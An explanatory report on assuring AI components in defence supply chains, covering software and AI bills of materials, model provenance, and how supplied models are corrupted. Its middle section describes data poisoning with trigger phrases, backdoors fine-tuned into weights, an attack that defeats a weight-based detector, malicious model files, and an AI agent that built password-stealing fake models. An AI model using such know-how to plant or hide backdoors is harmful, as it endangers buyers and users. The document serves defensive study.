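# Assurance of AI components in defence supply chains: standards, bills of materials and model provenance

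## The parts of an AI-enabled defence system and who supplies them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in video, steer drones, transcribe intercepted speech and draft reports. The firms that sell these systems seldom build every part themselves. They download models that other organisations trained, buy or borrow data, and add software libraries, chips and online services from other suppliers. A defence ministry therefore relies on organisations with which it has no contract and whose names it may not know.

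Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what its users need. Assuring AI components means establishing what the bought-in parts are, who made them, whether they arrived unaltered and how they perform. The work draws on older practice for ordinary software, mainly the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. Much of the difficulty arises because a trained model differs from ordinary software.

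### A drone camera that flags vehicles

The guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries.

Suppose a defence ministry orders a small reconnaissance drone. Its camera system marks vehicles in the video and drafts a written report on the footage after each flight. The prime contractor, the firm that signs the contract, builds the drone and hires a subcontractor for the vision software.

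The subcontractor starts with a vision model downloaded from a public repository. The model is a fixed pattern of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The original developer trained it by feeding in an image with a known answer ("truck, upper left"), comparing the model's output with that answer, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeating this over a very large collection of images. Whatever the model learned is in the weights, and anyone who has the weight files can run or alter the model. This developer lets anyone download those files, so the model is called an open-weight model.

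The downloaded model recognises everyday objects but does poorly on vehicles seen from 300 metres up. The subcontractor therefore fine-tunes it by running the same training procedure from the existing weights on a smaller set of new images. These come from a public dataset of aerial photographs, a commercial survey company and the ministry's own test flights. A labelling firm draws a box around each vehicle and names its type. Training treats these labels as the correct answers, so the model also learns the firm's mistakes.

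On the drone, an open-source inference library loads the finished weights and runs the model on each video frame. The calculations run on an accelerator chip, a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic. An AI company's language model generates the reports. Software at the ground station sends it the list of detections through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to call another over a network, and receives a few paragraphs of text.

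| Part | Who supplies it | What reaches the prime contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision model | Outside developer, through a public repository | Nothing directly; the subcontractor has altered the weights |
| Images for fine-tuning | Public dataset, survey company, ministry | Nothing |
| Labels | Labelling firm | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned vision model | Subcontractor | Weight files |
| Inference library | Open-source project | Software files |
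| Accelerator chip | Chip company and its manufacturers | Hardware |
| Language model | AI company | Text, over the API |

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian engineers who save time and money by building on open-source vision models. One company, ZIR System, sells a camera and computer the size of a bar of soap, with a model that identifies trucks, tanks and civilian cars from a kilometre away. Ukraine's defence ministry did not have enough people to label its own footage, so volunteers and private firms helped. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers retrained open-source models on classified battle data, often for a specific sector of the front and specific types of drone.

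### Tiers of suppliers

*Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, divides defence suppliers into prime contractors, major subcontractors, and lower tiers that provide parts, electronic components and raw materials. In the drone example, the vision subcontractor sits just below the prime contractor, and the labelling firm and the survey company sit below the subcontractor. The developer of the open-weight model and the maintainers of the inference library hardly fit this scheme, because they published files under a licence, sold nothing to anyone in the chain, and may not know that a drone maker uses their work.

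The US Department of Defense (DoD) has difficulty identifying its lower-tier suppliers even for physical parts. It estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to its weapons and other goods. According to GAO, the main federal procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of the 115 F-35 fighter contracts active between 2020 and 2024. Yet DoD learned through Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, that magnets in some of the aircraft came from China. By April 2025, a tracing effort begun in 2020 had country-of-origin data on the first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that it covered less than 10 percent of all the firms providing components and raw materials for those parts.

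DoD officials said the reason is that contracts do not require suppliers to hand over the information. GAO recommended that DoD test such a requirement, and still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026.

The drone's accelerator chip is an example of this problem. DoD estimates that 88 percent of microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. The vision model is probably harder to trace than the chip, because a download leaves no shipping papers or customs entry.

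### Models as files and models as services

The drone system contains two models, and the ministry stands in a very different position towards each.

The subcontractor delivers the vision model as files, so the prime contractor can store a copy, test it for as long as it likes and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the subcontractor goes out of business, the drone still works. But an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may also recover the model's weights. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software for this reason, since an adversary can copy the hardware within weeks.

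The AI company keeps the language model's weights on its own computers and returns only text, so the prime contractor has no model file to hash or store. The company could put a new version behind the same API overnight, and the ministry's test results would then no longer apply to the model writing the reports. Online software in general poses the same problem for bills of materials, because it changes so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

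### The software bill of materials

An SBOM lists the components of a piece of software and the relations between them as a tree. For example, the drone's ground-station program contains the inference library, which contains a smaller library for decoding images, which may contain others. People can read SBOMs, but they are mainly used by programs that search thousands of them at once.

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 required the US Department of Commerce to publish "minimum elements" for a software bill of materials within 60 days. The department's report, *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), set a common US baseline of seven data fields. Five describe each component: the supplier's name, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, and its dependency relationship, meaning which piece of software includes it. The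 other two identify who wrote the record and when.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, from the United States and 13 other countries, replaced that list with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has 17 fields. It keeps the original seven, some under new names, and adds three about the component: a hash, the algorithm that produced it, and the licence. The other seven new fields describe the SBOM itself: the author's digital signature, the SBOM's version, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, and the stage of development at which the author generated it.

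Two changes outside the data fields matter as much to a buyer. The 2021 baseline called for only top-level dependencies, while the 2026 text calls for every component, however deep in the dependency tree. The new text also tightens the rule on gaps, so a supplier that leaves a field empty should state whether it does not know the answer or is withholding it. Neither document creates a legal duty, so a supplier has to give its customer an SBOM only where a contract or some other rule requires one.

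An SBOM is usually put to the test when someone announces a flaw. Suppose researchers find a fault in version 3.2 of the inference library that lets a malicious file take over the computer that loads it. The public notice gives the library's identifier and the affected versions. The ministry's software searches its stored SBOMs for that identifier and finds it in the drone system and two other products nobody had thought of as related. The ministry then looks for a security advisory from the supplier, a machine-readable notice of whether the flaw affects the product and whether a fix is coming. Without the SBOMs, the ministry would have to write to every prime contractor and wait while each one asked its subcontractors.

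A complete SBOM also lets the ministry conclude, when the search finds nothing, that the flaw does not affect that product. However, a long history of known flaws is a poor reason to reject a component. The US Department of Commerce pointed out that more disclosed flaws may mean that researchers are paying attention and that the supplier handles their reports properly.

### Why a model fits the pattern badly

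AI systems are software, so a general SBOM covers much of the drone system without adjustment, including the inference library, but it does not adequately cover the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, therefore treats its list of elements for AI as an addition to the general SBOM.

A programmer who suspects the inference library can read its source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can tell from reading the weight files whether the model will miss a truck under snow. The files hold millions of numbers, none of which means "truck", so people learn how a model behaves mainly by running it. Searching for affected components on the day a fault is announced also works less well for models, because somebody must first have tied the fault to a specific version of a component. The subcontractor's fine-tuned model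 exists in only one product, and no outside researcher is likely to be examining it.

The training images and labels shaped the model's behaviour more than anything else the subcontractor did, but none of them is on the drone. CISA and its partners define a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. Read literally, this definition excludes the training images, because the model runs without them, and the original open-weight model, once the subcontractor has made its own altered copy. The same text lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, and a supplier could argue that this covers a dataset or even a file of weights. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may have components that the minimum elements do not capture, but they added no fields for them.

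Sometimes the supplier could not produce the training data if asked. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Government secrecy can have the same effect. Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved firms train models on its footage inside a protected environment, so a firm can leave with the finished weights but without the images.

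The last difficulty is that someone can alter a small share of a model's weights without changing the file's name or size, and the model may still give the right answer on every ordinary image. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that malicious modifications can be hard to detect before testing; one kind stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Comparing a file's hash with a reference value from the source reveals any later change, but not tampering that took place before the source published the file. Fine-tuning limits the use of hashes further. The subcontractor altered the weights on purpose, so its model's hash matches nothing in the public repository and cannot by itself show which model the subcontractor started from.

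Guidance differs on how many producers a model can have. CISA and its partners want exactly one producer for each component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several for a model, because different companies may have handled the original training and the fine-tuning. The G7 rule clearly fits the drone's vision model better.

### Record, proof and fitness

Provenance is the history of a component: who made it, from what, by what process, and who has handled it since. Lineage is the part of that history that identifies the earlier models or datasets the component derives from. Friedman and Leiserson also distinguish between a model's supplier, from whom the user obtained it, and its origin, the organisation that created, trained or published it. For the downloaded vision model, the repository is the supplier and the outside developer is the origin. The fine-tuned model's lineage includes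 the downloaded model.

A record of all this can be wrong. The subcontractor might name the wrong version of the original model by mistake, or name a respectable developer to hide an unacceptable one. A digital signature shows that the record came from the signer and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are accurate and complete. CISA and its partners place accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements. For ordinary software, they suggest tools that examine the finished program for components missing from the list. Proving that a model's record is true requires other evidence, such as signed statements made during training or tests that compare the model with the one it supposedly came from.

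An accurate record of a system's origin does not show that the system is fit for use. In 2022 a volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's defence ministry trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. According to CSIS, the models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and no longer moved freely along the roads. Nobody had tampered with the models, and a flawless record of their origin would not have prevented the problem. The team moved on to drone footage and assembled a validation dataset that shared no content with the training data. For a given type of tank, such a dataset would include vehicles in different colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes or covered by anti-drone nets.

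Good test results cannot replace the record either. The drone's vision model could find every vehicle on the test range and still be derived from a model made by a developer whose products the ministry has banned, and the tests would not reveal this.

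## How a supplied model or dataset can be corrupted or misdescribed

Most recorded attacks on supplied models put harmful software in the model file or beside it. Attacks on what a model has learned are harder to detect, but nearly all the public examples come from laboratories. A buyer can also end up with an unacceptable model without any attack, if the supplier's description leaves out a parent model or a licence condition.

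### Model files that run code when loaded

A program saves a model by writing its weights and structure to a file, which another program reads to rebuild the model. Some file formats hold only data, but pickle, an older format from the Python programming language, holds instructions that the loading program carries out. An attacker can add harmful instructions, which then run on any computer that loads the file. In the drone example, that would probably be the subcontractor's development machine, which may also hold the ministry's test footage.

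Data-only formats such as Safetensors prevent this, but Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. It found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Some models also come with their own Python scripts, which run if the user allows them to. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) covered about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs.

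Anyone with an account on a hub can publish a harmful file, though people rarely do. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and recorded what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about 4 in 10,000. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 among 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025, about 3 in 10,000, and manual inspection confirmed every one. An earlier scan found 91 in more than 705,000. The three scans used different methods on different file types, so comparing them cannot show whether the problem is growing.

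Many of these files do little harm. Ali and Case single out two of their 41 files as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the computer and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it, three days after its upload. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. In a collection of malicious files that researchers often use for testing, 18 of 80 do little more than print a message.

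Most scanners inspect a file without running it. Of the 41 malicious models, ModelScan caught 29 percent, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent and ModelAudit 93 percent. The comparison favours Ali and Case's own tool, because the 41 would exclude any malicious file that did nothing while their tool monitored it.

False alarms are as much of a problem. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, and Fickling flagged nearly all the harmless files it scanned. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in their sample "unsafe", but none was malicious. Most of the 21 were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models that a drone subcontractor might well choose. A prime contractor that rejected every flagged file would lose good vision models. It would be better for the subcontractor to open the file once on an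 isolated computer, save the weights in a data-only format and delete the original.

Conversion does not remove every danger. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (June 2026) reported a fault in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that allowed a model's configuration file to run code even when the user had switched off the model's own scripts. An ordinary SBOM search would find products that contain the faulty library.

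GGUF, a data format popular for running language models on local computers, has also carried malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with a combined 2,428 downloads. In the larger campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program inside two model files and later edited their chat templates, which prepare the user's text for the model, so that the model would prompt the user to run a command that unpacked the program. A customer who compared hashes would have noticed the edit but not the program, because it was in the files from the start.

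*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight Chinese model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the script. Pluto Security, the firm that found the campaign, estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000 and warned that the number of downloads does not equal the number of infected machines.

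### Poisoned training data

A supplier can also corrupt a model's training data. Suppose the drone project's labelling firm labels every truck with a certain painted symbol as a civilian car. The model will recognise ordinary trucks but report those with the symbol as civilian cars, and tests whose images do not include the symbol will not reveal the fault. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor and the symbol its trigger.

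The survey company or a contributor to the public dataset could do the same. Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so almost anyone can try to place text in their training data. An attacker may also take over a web address from which developers still download part of an old dataset.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training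 set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker therefore does not need more poisoned documents for a larger model, at least within this range of sizes.

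The backdoor in the experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. The experiment did not show that 250 web documents could teach a model to do something subtle and useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

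Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the subcontractor's situation. They fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. All these models process text, so the figures do not apply directly to a vision model.

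If the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share of the dataset, spot checks are a weak defence. If 250 of 100,000 image labels are false, an inspector who relabels 500 images at random would probably find only one or two of them, and could easily put those down to carelessness. A record of which firm labelled which images would help, because the inspector could then check the other work of the firm that produced the false labels.

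### Weights altered to respond to a trigger

An attacker who has the weights of a finished model can fine-tune a backdoor into it and pass it on, without needing to influence anybody else's data. The attacker could be the original developer, the subcontractor, someone who re-uploads a popular model, or an employee of any of them.

An intruder at the repository could also corrupt a supplied model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face through weak separation between customers. AI agents hacked the platform earlier in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*).

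A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary performance almost unchanged. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes three open-weight models with backdoors that respond to the meaning of a request. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and the models' scores on a common benchmark fell by less than 1 percent. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. In the drone project, the subcontractor would activate such a backdoor by fine-tuning the model as part of its normal job.

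TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA started in 2020, paid teams to detect backdoors in models for images, text and other tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested their detectors on models that the teams had not seen. Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor are hard to distinguish from the other weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach. Detectors built for images often failed on text.

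None of the teams found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training left backdoors in place.

Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored language models tending to memorise their poisoned training examples. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of those examples, then tests each fragment for signs that it takes over the model's attention or forces a fixed answer. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

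The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may miss triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code written differently each time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorised examples would reveal a trigger that was a concept (Harry Potter) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples from the model related to Harry Potter. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that take images. The scanner also needs the weight files, so the ministry could not use it on the language model behind the API.

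Khilar's method checks a fine-tuned model for backdoors without running it. It subtracts the weights of a trusted parent from those of the suspect model, does the same for a few harmless fine-tunes of that parent, and looks for a word fragment to which the suspect's changes respond unusually strongly. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, and there were no false alarms on six clean models. The models were small and the task was artificial. When Khilar built an attack that added the detector's measurement to the training as a penalty, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before.

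Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried a procedure that a prime contractor could copy. A language model reviewed a one-page summary of the words that a supplier's fine-tuning had affected most, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It caught none of the 12 backdoors that changed one character of the address, and none in 48 adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that a supplier may deliver in place of a full model.

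The same reviewer did better when given the results of a small test that ran both models on six example tasks, catching 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. This is evidence against relying on weights alone, although Bulut did not test the method against attackers who know it.

Backdoors are probably rare, so most alarms could be false even at a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent. If one supplied model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with Bulut's results would raise about 22 false alarms for every 1,000 models and would find the real backdoor 85 percent of the time. Somebody who can tell a backdoor from odd but harmless behaviour would have to investigate each alarm.

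Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. The proofs may not cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data.

Khilar's and Bulut's methods both compare the supplied model with a trusted copy of its parent model. If the subcontractor names the wrong parent in the paperwork, the comparison measures the difference between two unrelated sets of weights, which can invalidate the test.

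### Repository names taken over or imitated

Developers usually fetch a model from the hub using a name that combines the account name and the model name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old account name and upload a different model under the same model name. Programs that still use the original name will then download the replacement.

*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this weakness in Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and in thousands of open-source projects. SecurityWeek reported that Unit 42 demonstrated it on the two companies' products. AI applications hosted on model hubs have a similar problem. According to *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), an attacker can claim the web address of a deleted application, and websites that embed it will then show the attacker's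 version.

In May 2026 criminals used a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter to deliver software that stole passwords. It imitated the name of a real OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. The security firm HiddenLayer, as reported by longform.social, said the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the count was almost certainly inflated, so popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine.

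A bill of materials that gives only the model's name would not reveal a takeover, since the name stays the same. The subcontractor should record the exact revision (an identifier for one saved state of the repository) and the hash of each file. SC Media reports the researchers' advice to request models by revision or to keep a trusted copy in the project's own storage. Both measures protect a project only if its developers chose the right model rather than the imitation.

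### Undeclared parents and unsuitable licences

The original developer, like the subcontractor, might misstate a model's lineage, by mistake or on purpose. For example, the developer could have built on somebody else's model without saying so. This takes no special skill, because the supplier only has to write the wrong name or leave the field empty.

Fake repositories routinely misstate a model's parentage, as with the imitation Qwen2 models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reported another case, a supposed fine-tune of the open-weight model Llama 3.2 that contained a password stealer and no weights. Anyone who tries to use the model will discover these frauds. A concealed parent is harder to detect when the model works, and detecting it requires tests that compare the model's weights or answers with those of suspected parents.

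The parent's identity matters even when no ban applies, because a fine-tuned model may inherit its parent's behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves differently on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and attributed this to deliberate training by the developer. A ministry would have little reason to test its report-writing software on those topics unless it knew that the software used a model fine-tuned from this parent.

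Licences can cause problems even when nobody intends to deceive. A model's licence may exclude military use, and a dataset's licence may allow research but not commercial products. The person who uploads a fine-tuned model may also attach more generous terms than the parent model's licence permits. Testing the model cannot reveal these problems, so somebody has to list and read the licences of the parent models and datasets. An SBOM that omits the training images will also omit their licences.

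### How often anyone poisons a fielded system

Few cases of deliberate poisoning of systems in use are publicly known. Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. Searches of public repositories with TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or crude attempts. Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it treats as unwanted mail, but that involves no hidden trigger. Their report also mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training at the Chinese company ByteDance.

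The criminals who upload malicious files have little reason to use triggers. Harmful code can benefit them as soon as someone loads the file, whereas a trigger is useful only to an attacker who can guess where the model will be deployed and present the trigger there. Harmful code is also becoming easier to produce. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog traced a set of password-stealing fake models to an AI agent, which had leaked its operator's keys while testing the models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

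An intelligence service has different incentives from criminals. It can wait for years, it may know which firms supply a particular drone, and it can paint the trigger on its own trucks. The absence of known criminal attacks is therefore weak evidence that military targets are safe. The searches may also have missed attacks, since Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

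Researchers have found that models accidentally develop weaknesses that resemble planted ones. A model trained on images that show cows only on grass may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it without touching the supply chain. It makes sense for a defence ministry to look for unexplained failures whether or not it suspects sabotage.

| Failure route | Who could cause it | Seen outside experiments? | Records that would help | Tests that would help |
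|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file runs code | Anyone who publishes or re-uploads a model | Yes, in roughly 1 to 4 of every 10,000 models scanned | File format, hash, SBOM of the loading software | Malware scan; loading on an isolated computer |
| Poisoned training data | Data supplier, labelling firm, anyone whose material enters the dataset | Attempts against spam filters; otherwise experiments | Source and labeller of each part of the data | Relabelling a sample; searching for triggers |
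| Weights altered to respond to a trigger | Developer, re-uploader, subcontractor, insider, intruder at the repository | No confirmed sabotage of a fielded system | Original developer's hash, lineage | Comparison with the parent; trigger scan |
| Repository name taken over | Anyone who can register the freed name | Demonstrated by researchers; criminals use imitation names | Exact revision and hash | Checking the hash at each download |
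| Undeclared parent model | Subcontractor or any earlier developer | Yes, as false parentage in fake repositories | Signed statement of lineage | Comparison with suspected parents |
| Licence forbids the use | Any supplier who overlooks or misstates the terms | Needs no attacker | Licences of the model, its parents and its datasets | None; someone must read the terms |

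## What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), sometimes called an "SBOM for AI", is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. A defence buyer can use it to find out whether a system contains a particular model, who labelled its training images and which outside companies receive its data. Suppliers and buyers have not agreed on which fields an AIBOM should contain. Proposals published in 2026 range from a long list of fields by the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies to a much shorter one by a think tank.

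### The G7 agencies' 50 elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, which divides its elements into seven clusters. Its lists add up to 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48.

The 10 metadata elements describe the bill itself, and nine of them also appear in the general SBOM baseline from CISA and its partners. The author's name identifies whom to ask about an error and shows whether the firm that wrote the bill also made the product. The author's signature lets the buyer detect later changes to the bill. The bill's version and timestamp let the buyer pick the latest of several bills and check that it is no older than the software delivered. The buyer's software uses the name and version of the data format to read the file. The name and version of the tool that generated the bill let the buyer find every bill it produced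 if the tool turns out to miss some type of component. The generation context, or stage of development, matters because a list drawn from source code may differ from one drawn from the finished program.

The tenth element, the dependency relationship, is broader than in the general baseline because it also covers components largely derived from others. The subcontractor can therefore record that its fine-tuned model is derived from the downloaded one, and the ministry can search for every product derived from the same model.

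**System (9).** The system's name, producer, version and timestamp let the buyer match the bill to the product and see whether the product predates a fix. The buyer can compare the list of components with what is installed. The data-flow element traces how information moves between the parts and to outside services, so in the drone system it would show that the ground station sends lists of detected vehicles to an AI company. The data-usage element covers what is done with the data, such as whether the company logs those lists or uses them to improve its models. A ministry might reject the system because of these two entries. The input and output properties could show that the system expects colour video, not thermal images. The intended application area shows whether the producer designed the system for the buyer's purpose.

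**Models (13).** The name, identifiers, version, timestamp and producer show which model the bill covers. Developers reuse and abbreviate names, so a search works better with the identifiers and version. The buyer can check the delivered file using the hash value and hash algorithm. The document allows a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files, so the supplier also needs to state which file it hashed.

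The model description covers capabilities, known limitations and lineage. The subcontractor could use it to warn that its training images included little snow. Programs search free text poorly, so a buyer would benefit from asking for the lineage under the dependency relationship too. The model properties include the model's size and architecture (the arrangement of its calculations). The buyer can compare these with the delivered file and, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's architecture, with the claimed parent. The input and output properties include how much text a language model can take in at once. The training properties list the stages of training, which indicates how many organisations may have shaped the weights. The licence element gives the terms of use and records whether the developer released the weights, architecture, data or training method openly. The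 external references link to research papers and to the model card, a structured description of the model's origin, intended use, performance and known gaps.

**Datasets (10).** These elements cover the training data, which an ordinary SBOM can leave out. The buyer can use a dataset's name and identifier to check whether a system depends on data later found to be poisoned, and the hash to check whether the supplier used the corrupted release. The description states what the dataset was for, which helps the ministry check that the supplier did not test the model on its own training images. The content element gives the subject and file format. The provenance element covers sources, collection, cleaning and labelling, so it could name the labelling firm. The sensitivity element flags personal, copyrighted or national security data. The dependency relationship names the software used to make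 the dataset and any earlier dataset it was built from, and the licence sets the terms of use. The document's examples of statistical properties, such as mean and variance, suit sensor readings better than photographs. A count of images by season and vehicle type would be more useful to the drone's buyer.

A supplier can complete these elements without handing over the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes this as binding the data to the model instead of exposing it, with the bill containing only identifiers and hashes. The bill could list the ministry's test footage this way even if the footage is classified, although its description might then need protection too.

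**Infrastructure (2), security (4) and performance (2).** The infrastructure software element covers the firmware, libraries and other programs that the system needs. The infrastructure hardware element links to a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), if one exists. Both help the ministry find every system that uses a faulty library or chip. The security elements list protective measures, certifications, the producer's instructions for reporting flaws, and a link to known vulnerabilities. The buyer can use them to check whether the product meets its security rules and to find out where to look when someone announces a flaw.

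The performance elements are security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and operational indicators, such as uptime and response time. The examples do not include accuracy, so a drone maker could complete both elements without stating how many vehicles the model misses. The ministry would then have to find that figure in the model card or measure it.

Two omissions matter in defence. None of the 50 elements explicitly records country of origin, so the ministry would have to infer it from the producer or the dataset's sources. The working group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, which would help a buyer judge the damage a compromised system could do. It left this out because countries may handle the matter differently, for example through safety rules.

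### A shorter list, and a package for DoD

Friedman and Leiserson propose 23 fields, 13 for datasets and 10 for models. They offer 18 of these as a starting point because they consider the information useful and obtainable today. The dataset fields in this starting set are the name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator and supporting documents. The model fields are similar, but with identifiers, origin and lineage in place of location, sensitivity and creator. An integrity reference is a hash or an equivalent fingerprint, which they allow because a very large or scattered collection of files can be difficult to hash.

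They set five fields aside for later:

- **Data origin:** the underlying sources of a dataset. Downstream users may not know them, may be unable to verify them and may struggle to express them in a form that programs can process.
- **Data lineage:** the earlier datasets from which a dataset derives. Each of these brings its own problems of naming, versions and integrity.
- **Country of origin:** many datasets combine material from several countries. The drone's public dataset of aerial photographs might come from a dozen, so a single entry would be wrong.
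- **Processing history:** cleaning, filtering and other changes. The terms lack settled definitions, and a firm may not know what happened before it received the data.
- **Model role:** whether a model is, for example, a foundation model or an adapter. A finite list of roles seems possible, but nobody has agreed on one.

Friedman and Leiserson postpone these fields because they are hard to standardise, but acknowledge that many may prove important for national security. A defence ministry may therefore need some of them before other buyers do. Model lineage is in the starting group, although Friedman and Leiserson expect it to be difficult to document when a developer has merged several models or retrained one extensively.

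Public models give a rough idea of what information a buyer can obtain. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill contained a name, a version and an identifier. A licence appeared in 73 percent, datasets in 39 percent and technical limitations in 17 percent. The true figures are probably higher, because the tool can miss information that publishers supplied. For example, it implausibly found no statement of intended use for any model. Still, the results suggest that a buyer can expect basic identification now and will often have to ask about training data.

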